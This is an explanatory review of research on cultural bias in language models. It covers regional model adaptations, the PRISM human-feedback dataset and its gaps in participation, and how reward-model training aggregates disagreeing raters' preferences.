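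This is the largest loss in the study, but part of it is probably due to a weaker ability to apply rules or answer this kind of question, rather than to Indian training erasing knowledge of India. Sarvam-M also did worse than Mistral when the prompt stated the relevant rule, for example that people in the culture avoid eating with their left hand, and so required hardly any cultural knowledge. It scored 64 per cent on these versions, compared with 78 for Mistral. On the American scenarios with the rule stated, it scored 77 per cent, compared with 88 for Mistral.

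The comparisons also don't isolate the effect of adapting a model to India. Developers often start from a pretrained model without chat training, but Agarwal and colleagues used the chat versions of the originals because the tasks required following instructions. Some of the differences may therefore come from the two companies' chat training rather than the adaptation. This matters most for opinions, since ordinary fine-tuning can change the positions a model takes.

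The study also tested the models in use, which few others do. It recruited 115 Indians online to write short texts about their favourite festival, food and public figure, and an email asking their boss for a holiday. Twenty-four people wrote without help. The others could accept or reject suggestions as they typed: 36 had suggestions from GPT-4o, 29 from Sarvam-M, and 26 from a version of Sarvam-M told that the user was Indian.

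For food and public figures, 92 per cent of Sarvam-M's first suggestions weren't Indian. They included pizza, sushi, Oprah Winfrey and the Pakistani activist Malala Yousafzai. Sarvam-M did better on festivals, where it usually suggested Diwali while GPT-4o suggested Christmas. But when one participant chose Indian Independence Day, Sarvam-M suggested a barbecue, which is how Americans celebrate their own Independence Day.

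Telling Sarvam-M that the user was Indian made all its first suggestions Indian. The researchers thought the descriptions still sounded like a tourist brochure, with phrases such as "spices that tell a story", but they didn't ask the participants whether this style sounded foreign to them.

The researchers also used a language model to measure how similar the assisted texts were to those written without help. The average similarity was 0.559 with GPT-4o, 0.575 with Sarvam-M, and 0.578 with the version told about the user. The paper concludes that Indic models preserve Indian writing styles no better than a global model, though this result slightly favours Sarvam-M. The difference is small, and the analysis doesn't seem to account for each participant having written four texts, so the result is weak evidence either way.

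### A more successful adaptation to Arabic

An earlier comparison from Egypt gives more support to regional training. *Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (AlKhamissi et al., 2024) compared the chat version of Llama 2 with AceGPT, a version of Llama 2 adapted to Arabic, with both models at 13 billion parameters. AceGPT already had the best results among open Arabic models on a test of Arabic culture and values.

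The researchers matched 303 profiles of World Values Survey respondents in Egypt with 303 profiles of respondents in the United States of the same sex, age, social class, education and marital status. The models answered 30 survey questions as each person, in English and in Arabic. The researchers left out cases where an Egyptian and the matching American had given the same answer, since these can't show which country a model resembles.

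In the table, the exact score is the percentage of answers that matched the real person's. The partial score also gives credit for a nearby answer on questions with an ordered scale.

| Model and language | Egypt, exact | Egypt, partial | United States, exact | United States, partial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, English | 25.6 | 48.0 | 37.4 | 63.9 |
| AceGPT, English | 28.8 | 46.2 | 29.9 | 54.6 |
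| Llama 2, Arabic | 23.3 | 44.7 | 36.0 | 62.3 |
| AceGPT, Arabic | 30.6 | 49.5 | 25.5 | 51.1 |

AceGPT was closer to Egyptians than Llama 2 was on both scores, and much further from Americans, when tested in Arabic, the language its users are likely to write in. AlKhamissi and colleagues write that every model they tested was closer to Americans than to Egyptians, but AceGPT in Arabic was closer to Egyptians on the exact score.

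The adaptation seems to have removed more American opinion than it added Egyptian opinion. Averaged over the two languages, AceGPT's exact score rose by 5 points for Egypt and fell by 9 for the United States. Its partial score rose by 1.5 points for Egypt and fell by 10 for the United States. The researchers describe the American losses as forgetting.

Some of this could again come from less decisive answers. A model that chose at random would get the same score for both countries on average, and AceGPT's two scores in English are nearly equal. But randomness can't easily explain why AceGPT moved towards Egypt when the language changed to Arabic. Llama 2 moved away from Egypt with the same change. Arabic training apparently gave AceGPT some connection between the language and Egyptian views.

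With a good prompt, GPT-3.5 did about as well as AceGPT. The researchers told it to reason like an anthropologist about the person's background, experience and culture before answering in English, which raised its exact score for Egypt from 24.4 to 28.4 and its partial score from 48.3 to 51.0. The partial score was higher than AceGPT's in Arabic, and the exact score was a little lower.

### Does it matter where a model comes from?

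*Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) found that both Chinese and American models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people on the World Values Survey and a questionnaire about moral values. China is the best place to look for an effect of national origin, because its companies build some of the world's strongest models and have plenty of local text, and its government requires Chinese models to embed socialist values.

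*The American Ghost in the Machine*, from December 2025, reached a similar conclusion with Hofstede's survey. It put the survey's 24 questions 50 times to each of eight models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and two from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It then added up the differences between the model's scores and a country's scores on six dimensions, and counted a difference of less than 15 points per dimension as strong alignment.

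None of the eight models aligned strongly with China, whether or not the prompt named the country. When it did not, the two DeepSeek models were the furthest from China, differing by more than 40 points per dimension. DeepSeek-V3.1 was the closest of all eight to the United States, differing by about 9 points. GPT-4, an American model, was the only one that resembled China at least moderately.

The French model Mistral Large is a similar case. When told to answer as a French person, its scores differed from France's by 212 points in total and from those of the United States by 132. All the other models' scores were also closer to the United States than to France, so the survey may be part of the problem. On 10 of the 24 questions, average answers barely varied between models or between the countries named in the prompt. Each dimension's results depend mostly on one or two questions.

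Other researchers have found that a model's origin does matter. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* found evidence of this by comparing American and Chinese models, using a model to label the cultural values in their responses to statements from real debates. According to Plum and colleagues, Karinshak and colleagues had a panel of models assess open-ended writing and found that Chinese and American models each reflected some values of their home culture.

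These findings are compatible, because a Chinese model can reflect Chinese values more than an American model does and still be closer to Americans than to Chinese people. The kind of test probably affects the results too. Both studies that found American values in Chinese models relied on questionnaires, and Karinshak and colleagues thought that simple questions could miss differences that appear in longer writing. But the studies that found an effect of a model's origin used models to label the text, and those models may have been biased towards labelling Chinese text as expressing Chinese values.

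The country a model comes from is therefore a poor guide to its values. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* also warns that a developer's location isn't evidence that a model represents the people who live there.

### Which models know most about a region?

Global models compete strongly with regional and national models on local knowledge. For the benchmark *INCLUDE-2.0*, Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026) collected more than 220,000 multiple-choice questions in 91 languages from 86 countries, mostly from school, university and professional exams. Some questions, such as those about mathematics, need no local knowledge. Others cover local laws, well-documented facts about a country, or subjects recorded mainly in local sources, such as traditional instruments and regional dishes.

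Gemini 3.5 Flash had the highest average score, with 79.7 per cent correct in the original languages. It came first in 55 languages and trailed in the other 36, though the gap was statistically significant in only 8 of those. The benchmark's detailed results show which model won in nine of those 36 languages, and none of the winners is a regional model.

| Language | Best model | Best score | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
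|---|---|---|---|
| Tangale | Mistral 7B | 34.1% | 25.3% |
| Maithili | Gemma 3 12B | 47.1% | 37.1% |
| Jju | Mistral 7B | 34.4% | 29.6% |
| Idoma | GPT-5.5 | 47.0% | 42.7% |
| Oromo | Gemma 3 4B | 27.0% | 23.3% |
| Azerbaijani | GPT-5.5 | 83.9% | 83.0% |
| Turkish | GPT-5.5 | 94.8% | 94.3% |
| Dutch | GPT-5.5 | 90.5% | 90.3% |
| Kannada | GPT-5.5 | 78.4% | 78.2% |

The small models' wins look less impressive given that guessing is expected to score 25 per cent. Mistral 7B averaged only 35.7 per cent across all languages, so it probably has no special knowledge of Tangale or Jju, two languages of Nigeria. In Kannada, GPT-5.5 won by one question out of 541.

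The benchmark can't show whether a good regional model would have outperformed the others, because Romanou and colleagues tested almost none. The closest was the Swiss model Apertus, but it is meant for many languages, and none of the questions came from Switzerland.

The results show that a regional model could help most with knowledge that mainly local sources record. The four leading commercial models scored an average of 14.5 points lower on this knowledge than on well-documented facts about a place. On 14 per cent of questions about particular countries, the tested models as a group did no better than guessing in either the original language or English. The share was 34 per cent for Ghana and 30 per cent for Nigeria. Global models seem to lack this knowledge altogether, so rewording the prompt is unlikely to help. A developer would need local material that contains it.

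### How far does the Indian result generalise?

The Indian finding about knowledge doesn't generalise well. Takase and Honda found that further training on Japanese text roughly doubled a Llama model's scores on cultural knowledge, so adaptation can teach a model a great deal about a country. The difference is most likely due to the training material, since the Japanese developers used large amounts of Japanese text, while several of the Indian ones relied on translated instructions. The Indian results are therefore better evidence against adapting models with translated instructions than against regional models in general.

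Other studies also support the finding about values. Chinese models often give American answers despite having far more local text and money behind them, and even AceGPT moved away from Americans more than towards Egyptians. *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs* (2025) found that national models help with languages that have little text online but don't always serve their intended users as well as claimed. However, most of these comparisons test whether a model is closer to one country or to the United States, and a model can fail that test and still have improved, as the Indian opinion scores suggest.

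The age and size of the models are a bigger limitation. Two of the four direct comparisons in India started from Llama 2, which dates from 2023, and no Indian model in the study had more than 24 billion parameters. Agarwal and colleagues respond that it is worth finding the faults of early models first, because companies such as Sarvam in India and Sakana in Japan are already building much larger ones. But they found no Indian model comparable in size to the leading global ones, so they couldn't test whether a large model pretrained mostly on Indian writing would have Indian values.

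## How is human feedback gathered from many countries, and who is missing?

Another way to reduce cultural bias is to change who rates a model's responses. In the early years of RLHF, few people supplied the ratings. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* notes that many preference judgements come from a very small pool of raters, some of whom work for the developer. Opening the rating to volunteers doesn't necessarily help. In one crowdsourced dataset, 89.1 per cent of the raters identified as male, and the median age of all raters was 26.

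*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) compiles figures on where the raters in five early studies lived. In the study by Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, 28 people, all in the United States, supplied more than 80 per cent of the feedback. The raters for Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind all lived in the United Kingdom. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI had a more international group. Of the raters who answered their questionnaire, 22 per cent lived in the Philippines, 22 per cent in Bangladesh and 17 per cent in the United States.

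Developers often tell raters what a good response looks like, and a rater who follows those instructions is applying the developer's judgement. Hiring raters in Bangladesh therefore doesn't mean that Bangladeshi views shape the model. Unlike the early studies, PRISM gave raters no guidelines about what to prefer, and it recruited more widely.

### How PRISM collected its ratings

Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 English-speaking adults in late 2023 through Prolific, a website where people do research tasks for pay. The task took 70 minutes on average and paid £9 an hour.

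PRISM participants began with a survey about their background and their experience with language models. They described their values in a few sentences, wrote instructions for a model to follow, and scored how important various qualities were to them. Factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness averaged between 86 and 89 out of 100. Aligning a model with values averaged only 54, with scores spread widely on both sides, so participants disagreed about whether they wanted this alignment, which PRISM was meant to support.

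Of the 1,500 participants, 1,396 went on to talk to models. The researchers asked for six conversations each, two of every type:

- In an unguided conversation, people could talk about anything.
- In a values-guided conversation, they chose something important to them or representing their values, such as work, religion or family.
- In a controversy-guided conversation, they chose something that people in their community, culture or country would disagree about.

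Up to four models, drawn at random from a pool of 21, responded to the opening message. The participant scored each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and the software recorded the slider's position as a number from 1 to 100 without displaying it. The highest-scoring model continued the conversation, giving two versions of each further response for the participant to score. Afterwards, participants rated possible reasons for their choice. This produced 8,011 conversations and 68,371 scored responses, each linked to the participant's survey answers.

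A slider captures how strongly someone prefers a response, which a choice between two responses can't. But people use sliders differently. Eight participants who opened with "hello" received the same greeting, and their average scores for it ranged from 21 to 100. In the 40 cases where at least two people rated the same response to the same message, the highest and lowest scores differed by 35 points on average. When one person saw identical responses side by side, the average gap was 6 points. Most of the variation is therefore between people, but some of that reflects how they use the scale rather than what they value.

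Few cases are shared because people choose their own topics. In other datasets, such as DICES, several people rate the same conversation. This makes disagreement easier to measure, but the raters don't choose the topic.

### Do people in different places raise different topics?

Kirk and colleagues used software to sort the opening messages by meaning. It placed about 70 per cent of them in 22 topics, such as abortion, immigration and recipes. The researchers then estimated how a person's gender, age, ethnicity, religion and region of birth affected the chance of raising each topic, adjusting for the type of conversation.

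About 11 per cent of these relationships were statistically significant, compared with the roughly 1 per cent expected by chance. The clearest regional result was that people from every other region asked about abortion less often than Americans did. Several other differences were unrelated to geography. For example, older people raised elections and travel more often than younger people did.

The researchers also found 273 groups of opening messages with almost the same meaning, averaging just under four messages each. In 84 per cent of the groups, the people who wrote the messages were at least as varied in background as a random sample would be. Fourteen people from across every region asked whether God exists, half of them religious and half not.

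People from different places seem to share most of their topics. The exceptions were mostly local issues. Americans discussed their gun laws, people in the United Kingdom discussed Scottish independence, and people in Australia and New Zealand discussed treaties with indigenous peoples. A dataset without raters in Pakistan will therefore probably contain little about Pakistani politics.

### Does the best model depend on who is asked?

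To rank the 21 models, Kirk and colleagues treated each pair of opening responses as a contest and counted ratings within five points of each other as a tie. They imagined a community that starts with one model and repeatedly considers a randomly chosen challenger. The community switches with a probability equal to the challenger's share of wins against the current model. A model's score is the share of time the community spends with it in the long run. If there were only two models, one that won 60 per cent of contests would score 0.60.

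The ranking of models depended on which participants were included. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among participants in the United States. A small Llama model ranked seven places lower in Asia, and a small Mistral model ranked seven places higher in Africa.

These regional changes may not reflect real differences in preferences, because a model could move several places by chance. When the researchers drew random samples of 100 people from the whole dataset, which of the top ten models did best depended heavily on who was sampled. PRISM has only 60 participants born in Asia and 118 born in Africa, and the ranking left out some of them to balance the types of conversation.

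Topics also affected the ranking. Zephyr 7B, a small open model, did well in conversations about controversial subjects but poorly in unguided ones, and Claude 2 did the reverse. Two regions could therefore rank the models differently because people brought up different subjects, even if they would have scored the same responses the same way.

Kirk and colleagues then examined what happens when one group chooses a model for everyone. They repeatedly drew samples of people, such as 100 American men, found the existing model with the highest average rating in each sample, and checked how other participants had rated that model. Ideally, they would have trained a new model on each group's ratings, but this was beyond the scope of the study.

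Smaller samples were more likely to pick a model that people in general rated poorly. Choosing by men's ratings also tended to leave the US sample as a whole less satisfied than using the ratings of a representative sample of the same size. When 100 white participants chose the model, average satisfaction across the US sample was at least as high as when a representative group chose, but non-white participants were less satisfied.

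No model pleased everyone. In the United States, participants chose even the most popular model only 45 per cent of the time when it appeared with up to three others, compared with 25 per cent for a random choice among four. Results in the United Kingdom were similar. But the experiment compared groups only within each of these two countries, by gender, ethnicity and age, so it provides no evidence about how satisfied Chileans would be with a model chosen by Americans.

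### Who took part, and who didn't

PRISM's participants were born in 74 countries, but 23 of those countries had only one participant each. (The paper's count is 75, apparently because it includes "prefer not to say" as a country.) The next table shows where participants lived and how many people on Prolific met the entry conditions of speaking fluent English and living in the country where they were born.

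| Country of residence | Participants | Share of PRISM | Eligible people on Prolific |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 386 | 25.7% | 36,205 |
| United Kingdom | 340 | 22.7% | 33,678 |
| South Africa | 86 | 5.7% | 6,584 |
| New Zealand | 77 | 5.1% | 389 |
| Australia | 72 | 4.8% | 1,550 |
| Mexico | 67 | 4.5% | 1,943 |
| Chile | 65 | 4.3% | 416 |
| Israel | 61 | 4.1% | 272 |
| Canada | 54 | 3.6% | 3,031 |
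| 23 other European countries | 270 | 18.0% | 16,485 |
| Japan and South Korea | 18 | 1.2% | 32 (all of Asia except Israel) |
| Elsewhere or not stated | 4 | 0.3% | – |

Nearly half of the participants lived in the United States or the United Kingdom. This was partly deliberate, because the researchers wanted samples of at least 300 people that matched the census on age, ethnicity and gender, and Prolific offered these only for those two countries. But the US sample had too many white and middle-aged people. Correcting the samples as far as possible left 230 participants in the US and 243 in the UK.

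For the rest of the world, the researchers limited each country to 100 places and tried to recruit similar numbers from each region. This reduced the dominance of two countries that had about 70 per cent of the eligible people on Prolific, but it couldn't make up for the lack of eligible people elsewhere. All the eligible people in Africa were in South Africa, and there were only 32 in Asia outside Israel.

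No PRISM participants lived in India, China, Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria or Brazil. A few were born in these countries, including nine in India and four in China, but had moved away. Regional labels can hide such gaps, as 47 of the 50 participants born in the Middle East were from Israel. In the whole dataset, 31 participants were Muslim, and just over half of all participants described themselves as non-religious.

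*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* illustrates how few countries have enough data to be useful on their own.

A 2026 study adapted reward models to individual countries, excluding the United States and the United Kingdom and requiring more than 20 respondents per country. Only South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Chile, Israel and Canada qualified. Spain came next, with 18 residents in PRISM. The seven countries that qualified have only 54 to 86 people each, or roughly 290 to 460 conversations per country at the average of 5.3 per person.

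The English requirement also affects who represents a country. Mexicans who speak fluent English and do online research tasks probably differ from other Mexicans in education, income and contact with foreign media. About 99 per cent of the text in PRISM is English, so the dataset can't show how Mexicans would rate responses in Spanish, or whether they would raise different subjects. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that the dataset is still biased towards English-speaking crowdworkers.

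The candidate responses also limited what participants could choose, since they came from models that developers had already trained to behave in certain ways. Because participants had to continue the conversation with the model they scored highest, some may have picked one that was entertaining rather than one they agreed with.

### Tuning models on people's profiles

In *DiverValue-Bench*, Liang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used PRISM to train models to adapt to different people. They started from how important participants rated creativity, fluency, factuality, diversity, safety, personalisation and helpfulness. They counted a score of 80 or more as a high preference and 60 or less as a low one.

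GPT-4o then wrote questions for each person, using these preferences and the person's self-description, instructions and past conversations. For each question, it wrote one answer that fitted the preferences and one that deliberately didn't. After removing 258 poor examples, the researchers had 23,763 left, based on 1,396 people.

No PRISM participant saw or rated these answers, so the training data are synthetic. Other people checked a sample and agreed with GPT-4o about which answer fitted the profile in 97 per cent of the 6,383 cases where they made a choice. That is good evidence that the answers match the written profiles, but the people described might have chosen differently. The seven qualities also concern how a model should respond more than what a society believes. For example, someone in Chile and someone in Canada could want equally factual answers but disagree about divorce.

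The researchers used DPO to train small add-ons for four open models from the Llama 2 and Qwen families. They tested the models on data from people left out of the training set and on an outside set of examples about helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and following instructions.

| Model | DiverValue-Bench, before → after | Outside test, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 26.7 → 83.3 | 18.2 → 20.5 |
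| Llama 2 13B | 27.4 → 78.2 | 18.1 → 19.3 |
| Qwen 7B | 27.1 → 86.2 | 19.6 → 21.8 |
| Qwen 14B | 27.1 → 88.8 | 20.1 → 22.2 |

Liang and colleagues calculated these scores by comparing the average log-probability per token that the model assigned to each answer in a pair. They counted how often the fitting answer was ahead by more than 0, 0.2, 2, 4, 6 and 8, and averaged the six results, so the scores are not percentages of correct choices. A lead of 2 means that the model gives a typical token in the fitting answer about seven times the probability of one in the other answer, and a lead of 8 means almost 3,000 times.

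A model that always favoured the fitting answer by a lead of 1 would pass only two of the six thresholds and score 33. The untuned models scored about 27, so they may already have favoured the fitting answer in most cases. Much of the improvement probably comes from a wider gap between the two answers, which DPO trains a model to produce. The models may also have learned to recognise GPT-4o's deliberately wrong answers. Scores on the outside test rose by only 1.2 to 2.3 points, and that test didn't measure cultural fit.

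The study's figures for individual countries come from five commercial and open models without this tuning, so they don't show whether tuning helped some countries more than others. Each model answered the questions, and three judge models decided whether its answers fitted the person's preferences. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest overall, at 79 per cent, and DeepSeek-V3 scored lowest, at 63 per cent. Scores differed much more between countries of birth than between models.

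| Country of birth | People in PRISM | Lowest score of the five models | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honduras | 1 | 0% | 5.6% |
| Brazil | 1 | 5.6% | 27.8% |
| Kenya | 1 | 0% | 44.4% |
| Indonesia | 3 | 72.5% | 98.0% |
| Portugal | 8 | 82.9% | 94.9% |

Each of the three lowest rows describes one person who no longer lived in their country of birth. Six conversations with three questions each would give 18 questions per person, so 5.6 per cent would be one question. The models did badly with one Brazilian, but another could have produced a score like Portugal's. Liang and colleagues warn that the figures describe their sample rather than whole populations, but with so few people, the figures barely indicate where the problems might be.

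### Other collections of feedback

More recent projects have tried to fill some of PRISM's gaps. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduced the Community Alignment dataset, surveyed 15,000 people in five languages, using representative samples from five countries. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) has a multilingual section, but it is meant to supply general preference data for many tasks rather than to compare countries.

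| Dataset or study | Size | Where raters came from | Languages | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | 28 main raters | United States | English | Training an assistant |
| Ouyang and colleagues | 40 raters | Philippines, Bangladesh, United States and others | Mostly English | Training a model to follow instructions |
| Glaese and colleagues | 533 raters with known backgrounds | United Kingdom | English | Training a dialogue model |
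| PRISM | 1,500 people, 8,011 conversations | 37 countries of residence | 99% English | Studying differences between raters |
| DiverValue-Bench | 23,763 synthetic examples | Profiles of 1,396 PRISM participants | English | Testing and tuning models for different people |
| Community Alignment | 15,000 people in its survey | Five countries | English, French, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese | Training on varied preferences |
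| HelpSteer3-Preference | 40,476 examples | Two annotation companies | Several widely used languages | General preference training |

Community Alignment includes people whom PRISM's English requirement excluded, but researchers don't always use its examples in their original languages. *PALMs* (2026) used the dataset to train one model per country, after translating the Hindi, Portuguese, French and Italian examples into English with a small Qwen model. Translation makes it easier to compare populations without the effect of language, but it may also remove shades of politeness or familiarity that influenced the original choices.

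HelpSteer3-Preference shows another difficulty in comparing raters. Raters for its multilingual section called a response only "slightly better" more often than raters for the other sections did. This may reflect their training rather than a cultural difference in how people express opinions, because a different company supplied these raters and the researchers suspect that the companies trained their raters differently. The researchers also removed examples on which raters strongly disagreed, which makes the data more consistent but discards the cases where cultural differences would be most likely to appear.

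## Does one reward model trained on diverse raters average away their differences?

Even if a developer recruits raters in many countries and keeps the examples they disagree about, training the reward model can still lose the disagreement, because the usual method combines everyone's ratings and leaves out who gave them. People often call this "averaging", but the word covers two different outcomes. The majority may get its favourite response, or everyone may get a compromise.

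### How choices become scores

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 as a way of ranking things from paired comparisons. It gives each response a score, r, and assumes that the chance of a rater choosing response A over response B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

The chance is 50 per cent when the scores are equal, 73 per cent when A leads by 1 and 88 per cent when A leads by 2. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as likely as possible. For each choice, the loss is:

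Loss = −ln P(chosen over rejected)

The loss is 0.13 if the chosen response scores 2 points higher than the rejected one, and 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower, in which case training pushes the scores towards the opposite order. DPO uses the same formula with scores derived from the language model's own probabilities, so what follows also applies to DPO, even though it has no separate reward model.

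The reward model takes in the prompt and the response but no information about the rater, so it must give a response the same score whether a Chilean or a Canadian is judging it. Suppose the training data compares only two responses, A and B, and 70 per cent of choices favour A. The best-fitting model scores A higher by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. This difference is the same whether 70 per cent of raters always choose A and the rest always choose B, or every rater chooses A 70 per cent of the time, so the scores can't be used to tell whether raters disagree with each other or are each undecided.

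### What the scores add up to

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call anything that affects a choice but isn't given to the reward model "hidden context". A rater's culture is one example, and the instructions the rater received are another. They proved that training with hidden context ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule usually traced to the eighteenth century. To calculate a response's Borda count, take the share of choices it wins against each of the other responses and add up the shares. (Their version takes an average, which gives the same ranking.)

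The reason is fairly simple. At the lowest possible loss, changing any one score can't improve the fit. For each response, this happens when the wins the model predicts equal the wins in the data:

Σ P(A over each other response) = Σ observed share of choices A wins

Raising a response's score raises its predicted wins, so a response that wins more often in the data must end up with a higher score.

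The theorem assumes unlimited ratings, with every pair of responses shown equally often. It also assumes that the reward model can give any response any score, with a small penalty on large scores to stop them growing without limit when a response always wins. Real training doesn't fully meet these conditions. PRISM's raters, for example, rarely judged the same responses, so a reward model has to generalise from similar conversations.

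Results can be worse when the scores are less flexible. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a proof by Ge and colleagues that when a model calculates the score as a weighted sum of fixed features, Bradley–Terry training can rank one response above another even if every rater prefers the other. A large neural network is much more flexible, so the Borda count is probably a better guide to its behaviour, but not an exact one.

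### Two groups and three responses

Suppose someone asks whether to give a child a religious upbringing, and raters compare a secular, a balanced and a religious response. Group A makes up 70 per cent of the raters and ranks the responses in that order, best first. Group B makes up the other 30 per cent and ranks them in reverse. Everyone gives the same number of ratings, and every pair of responses appears equally often.

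If everyone always follows their own ranking, the secular response wins 70 per cent of the time against each of the others, which gives it a Borda count of 1.4. Suppose instead that A's members are less sure about their first choice and pick secular over balanced only 60 per cent of the time. The secular response then wins that comparison 0.7 × 0.6 = 42 per cent of the time, and the balanced one wins 58 per cent.

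| | Secular | Balanced | Religious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda count, A's preferences firm | 0.70 + 0.70 = **1.40** | 0.30 + 0.70 = 1.00 | 0.30 + 0.30 = 0.60 |
| Bradley–Terry score | 0.58 | 0.00 | −0.58 |
| Borda count, A less sure | 0.42 + 0.70 = 1.12 | 0.58 + 0.70 = **1.28** | 0.30 + 0.30 = 0.60 |
| Bradley–Terry score | 0.17 | 0.40 | −0.57 |

"Averaging" means majority rule in the first case and compromise in the second, although 70 per cent of raters still lean towards the secular response. Group B loses its first choice either way, but under the compromise it avoids its last choice. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists both dangers: training can dilute what a majority wants, and it can smooth away preferences that are rare but important.

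A compromise can also win when everyone's preferences are firm. In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), two people rank three colours in the order red, green, blue, and three people rank them blue, red, green. Blue beats each of the other colours by three votes to two. But red has the highest Borda count (7 wins, against 6 for blue and 2 for green) because it beats green five to nil, so blue would win if green were removed.

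So the result depends on which other responses raters see. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) gives a version of the Borda count that weights each opponent by how often it appears. By that formula, blue would win if green made up less than a fifth of the options shown. A developer who adds many weak responses that everyone dislikes could change which of the good responses wins. A response that never appears can't win, and *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* also demonstrates this limit on standard data collection.

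The Borda count also ignores how much a choice matters to someone. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to American colleges. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about grants for poorer students. Training would teach it to mention the grants less, which would help the majority slightly but could keep the others out of college. No method that uses only choices can reliably avoid this, because two groups can make identical choices while caring about them very differently. Scores like PRISM's contain only some of the missing information, because people use the slider so differently.

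### When one country supplies more ratings

The Borda count depends on each group's share of the ratings, so a group can gain influence just by supplying more of them. In the example with firm preferences, whichever group supplies more than half of the ratings gets its favourite. If A is less sure, the balanced response wins when A supplies between about 42 and 83 per cent of the ratings. The secular response wins above that range, and the religious one wins below it.

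People who rate more conversations also have more influence on the reward model. If each member of B gave three times as many ratings as each member of A, B would supply 56 per cent of the ratings despite being 30 per cent of the raters. If both groups had firm preferences, the model would then score the religious response higher.

Nearly half of PRISM's participants lived in the United States or the United Kingdom, so a reward model trained on all of its ratings gives the typical preferences of people there far more weight than those of Chileans or South Africans. Preferences also vary within countries, including on religion in the United States and the United Kingdom.

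Raters who understand the rule can also exploit it. Suppose A supplies 60 per cent of the ratings and has firm preferences. If B answers honestly, the secular response wins with a Borda count of 1.2. If B's members pretend to like the balanced response best, that response's count rises from 1.0 to 1.4 and it wins, so they avoid their last choice. Paid research participants are unlikely to do this, but it is more plausible if a government or campaign group organised the rating.

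### Optimisation removes what the scores left

The reward model still gives the less popular responses a score. Most of the narrowing happens afterwards, when the developer trains the language model against these scores. A penalty normally keeps it close to where it started. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the standard formula for the best possible result:

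new probability ∝ starting probability × exp(β × score)

A larger β means a weaker penalty. The table shows this for the example with firm preferences, where the starting language model gives each of the three responses equally often.

| | Secular | Balanced | Religious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters' first choices | 70% | 0% | 30% |
| Language model before training | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| After training, β = 1 | 53.2% | 29.9% | 16.8% |
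| After training, β = 5 | 94.4% | 5.3% | 0.3% |
| After training, β = 10 | 99.7% | 0.3% | 0.0% |

As the penalty disappears, the language model comes to give only the response with the highest Borda count. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) points out that a model that always gives the same response can't express a lack of consensus. If group A is less sure, the same training would produce the balanced response 46 per cent of the time with β = 1 and 91 per cent with β = 10. A reader in group B would see a compromise almost every time, and might reasonably assume everybody agrees with it.

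Group-relative policy optimisation, a popular training method, generates several responses to each prompt and rewards each for beating the others. According to *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026), this pushes a model towards the majority answer even when the reward is for matching a population's spread of opinion. Generating more responses per prompt doesn't remove the bias, but a corrected calculation does.

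### Predicting a spread instead of a score

Siththaranjan and colleagues also proposed a way to make disagreement visible. In distributional preference learning (DPL), the reward model predicts a range of possible scores for each response. One version predicts a mean, μ, and a standard deviation, σ, and replaces the Bradley–Terry formula with:

P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If raters split evenly over a response that would otherwise be clearly better or worse, the model can fit their choices by giving that response a large σ. The other version assigns probabilities to ten fixed scores.

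They first tried this on artificial data, in which each option was a number between 0 and 1. Options below 0.8 were worth their own value to everyone. Options above 0.8 were worth twice their value half the time and nothing the other half. An option at 0.9 is therefore worth 0.9 on average, but it has the same Borda count as an uncontroversial option at 0.4. Ordinary training closely followed the Borda count, as the theorem predicts, so it ranked the controversial options far lower than their average worth justified. DPL correctly gave them a wide spread of scores.

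The second experiment used real conversations from Anthropic. Some raters had chosen the more helpful response and others the less harmful one, but the training data didn't show which criterion each rater had used. The researchers trained reward models based on Llama 2 7B and tested them on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful response. The jailbreak rate is how often the reward model scored the harmful response above the safe one. "Cautious" means the model scored each response by the bottom 1 per cent of its predicted range.

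| Reward model | Ratings used | Jailbreak rate | Correct on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| DPL, mean and deviation | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| The same, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| DPL, ten scores | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| The same, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

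DPL also detected a conflict in the combined ratings. In the version that estimates a mean and deviation, differences between responses explained 89 per cent of the variation in scores for ratings of helpfulness alone and 77 per cent for ratings of harmlessness alone, but only 53 per cent for the two combined.

This problem was easier than a cultural one because there were only two criteria and the researchers had sharpened the conflict between them. In the original data, the criterion a rater had used could usually be inferred from the prompt, so the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel half of the examples by the opposite criterion. When GPT-3.5 used the same criterion as the human raters, its labels matched theirs only 63 per cent of the time, so some of the spread that DPL found may be noise in the labels.

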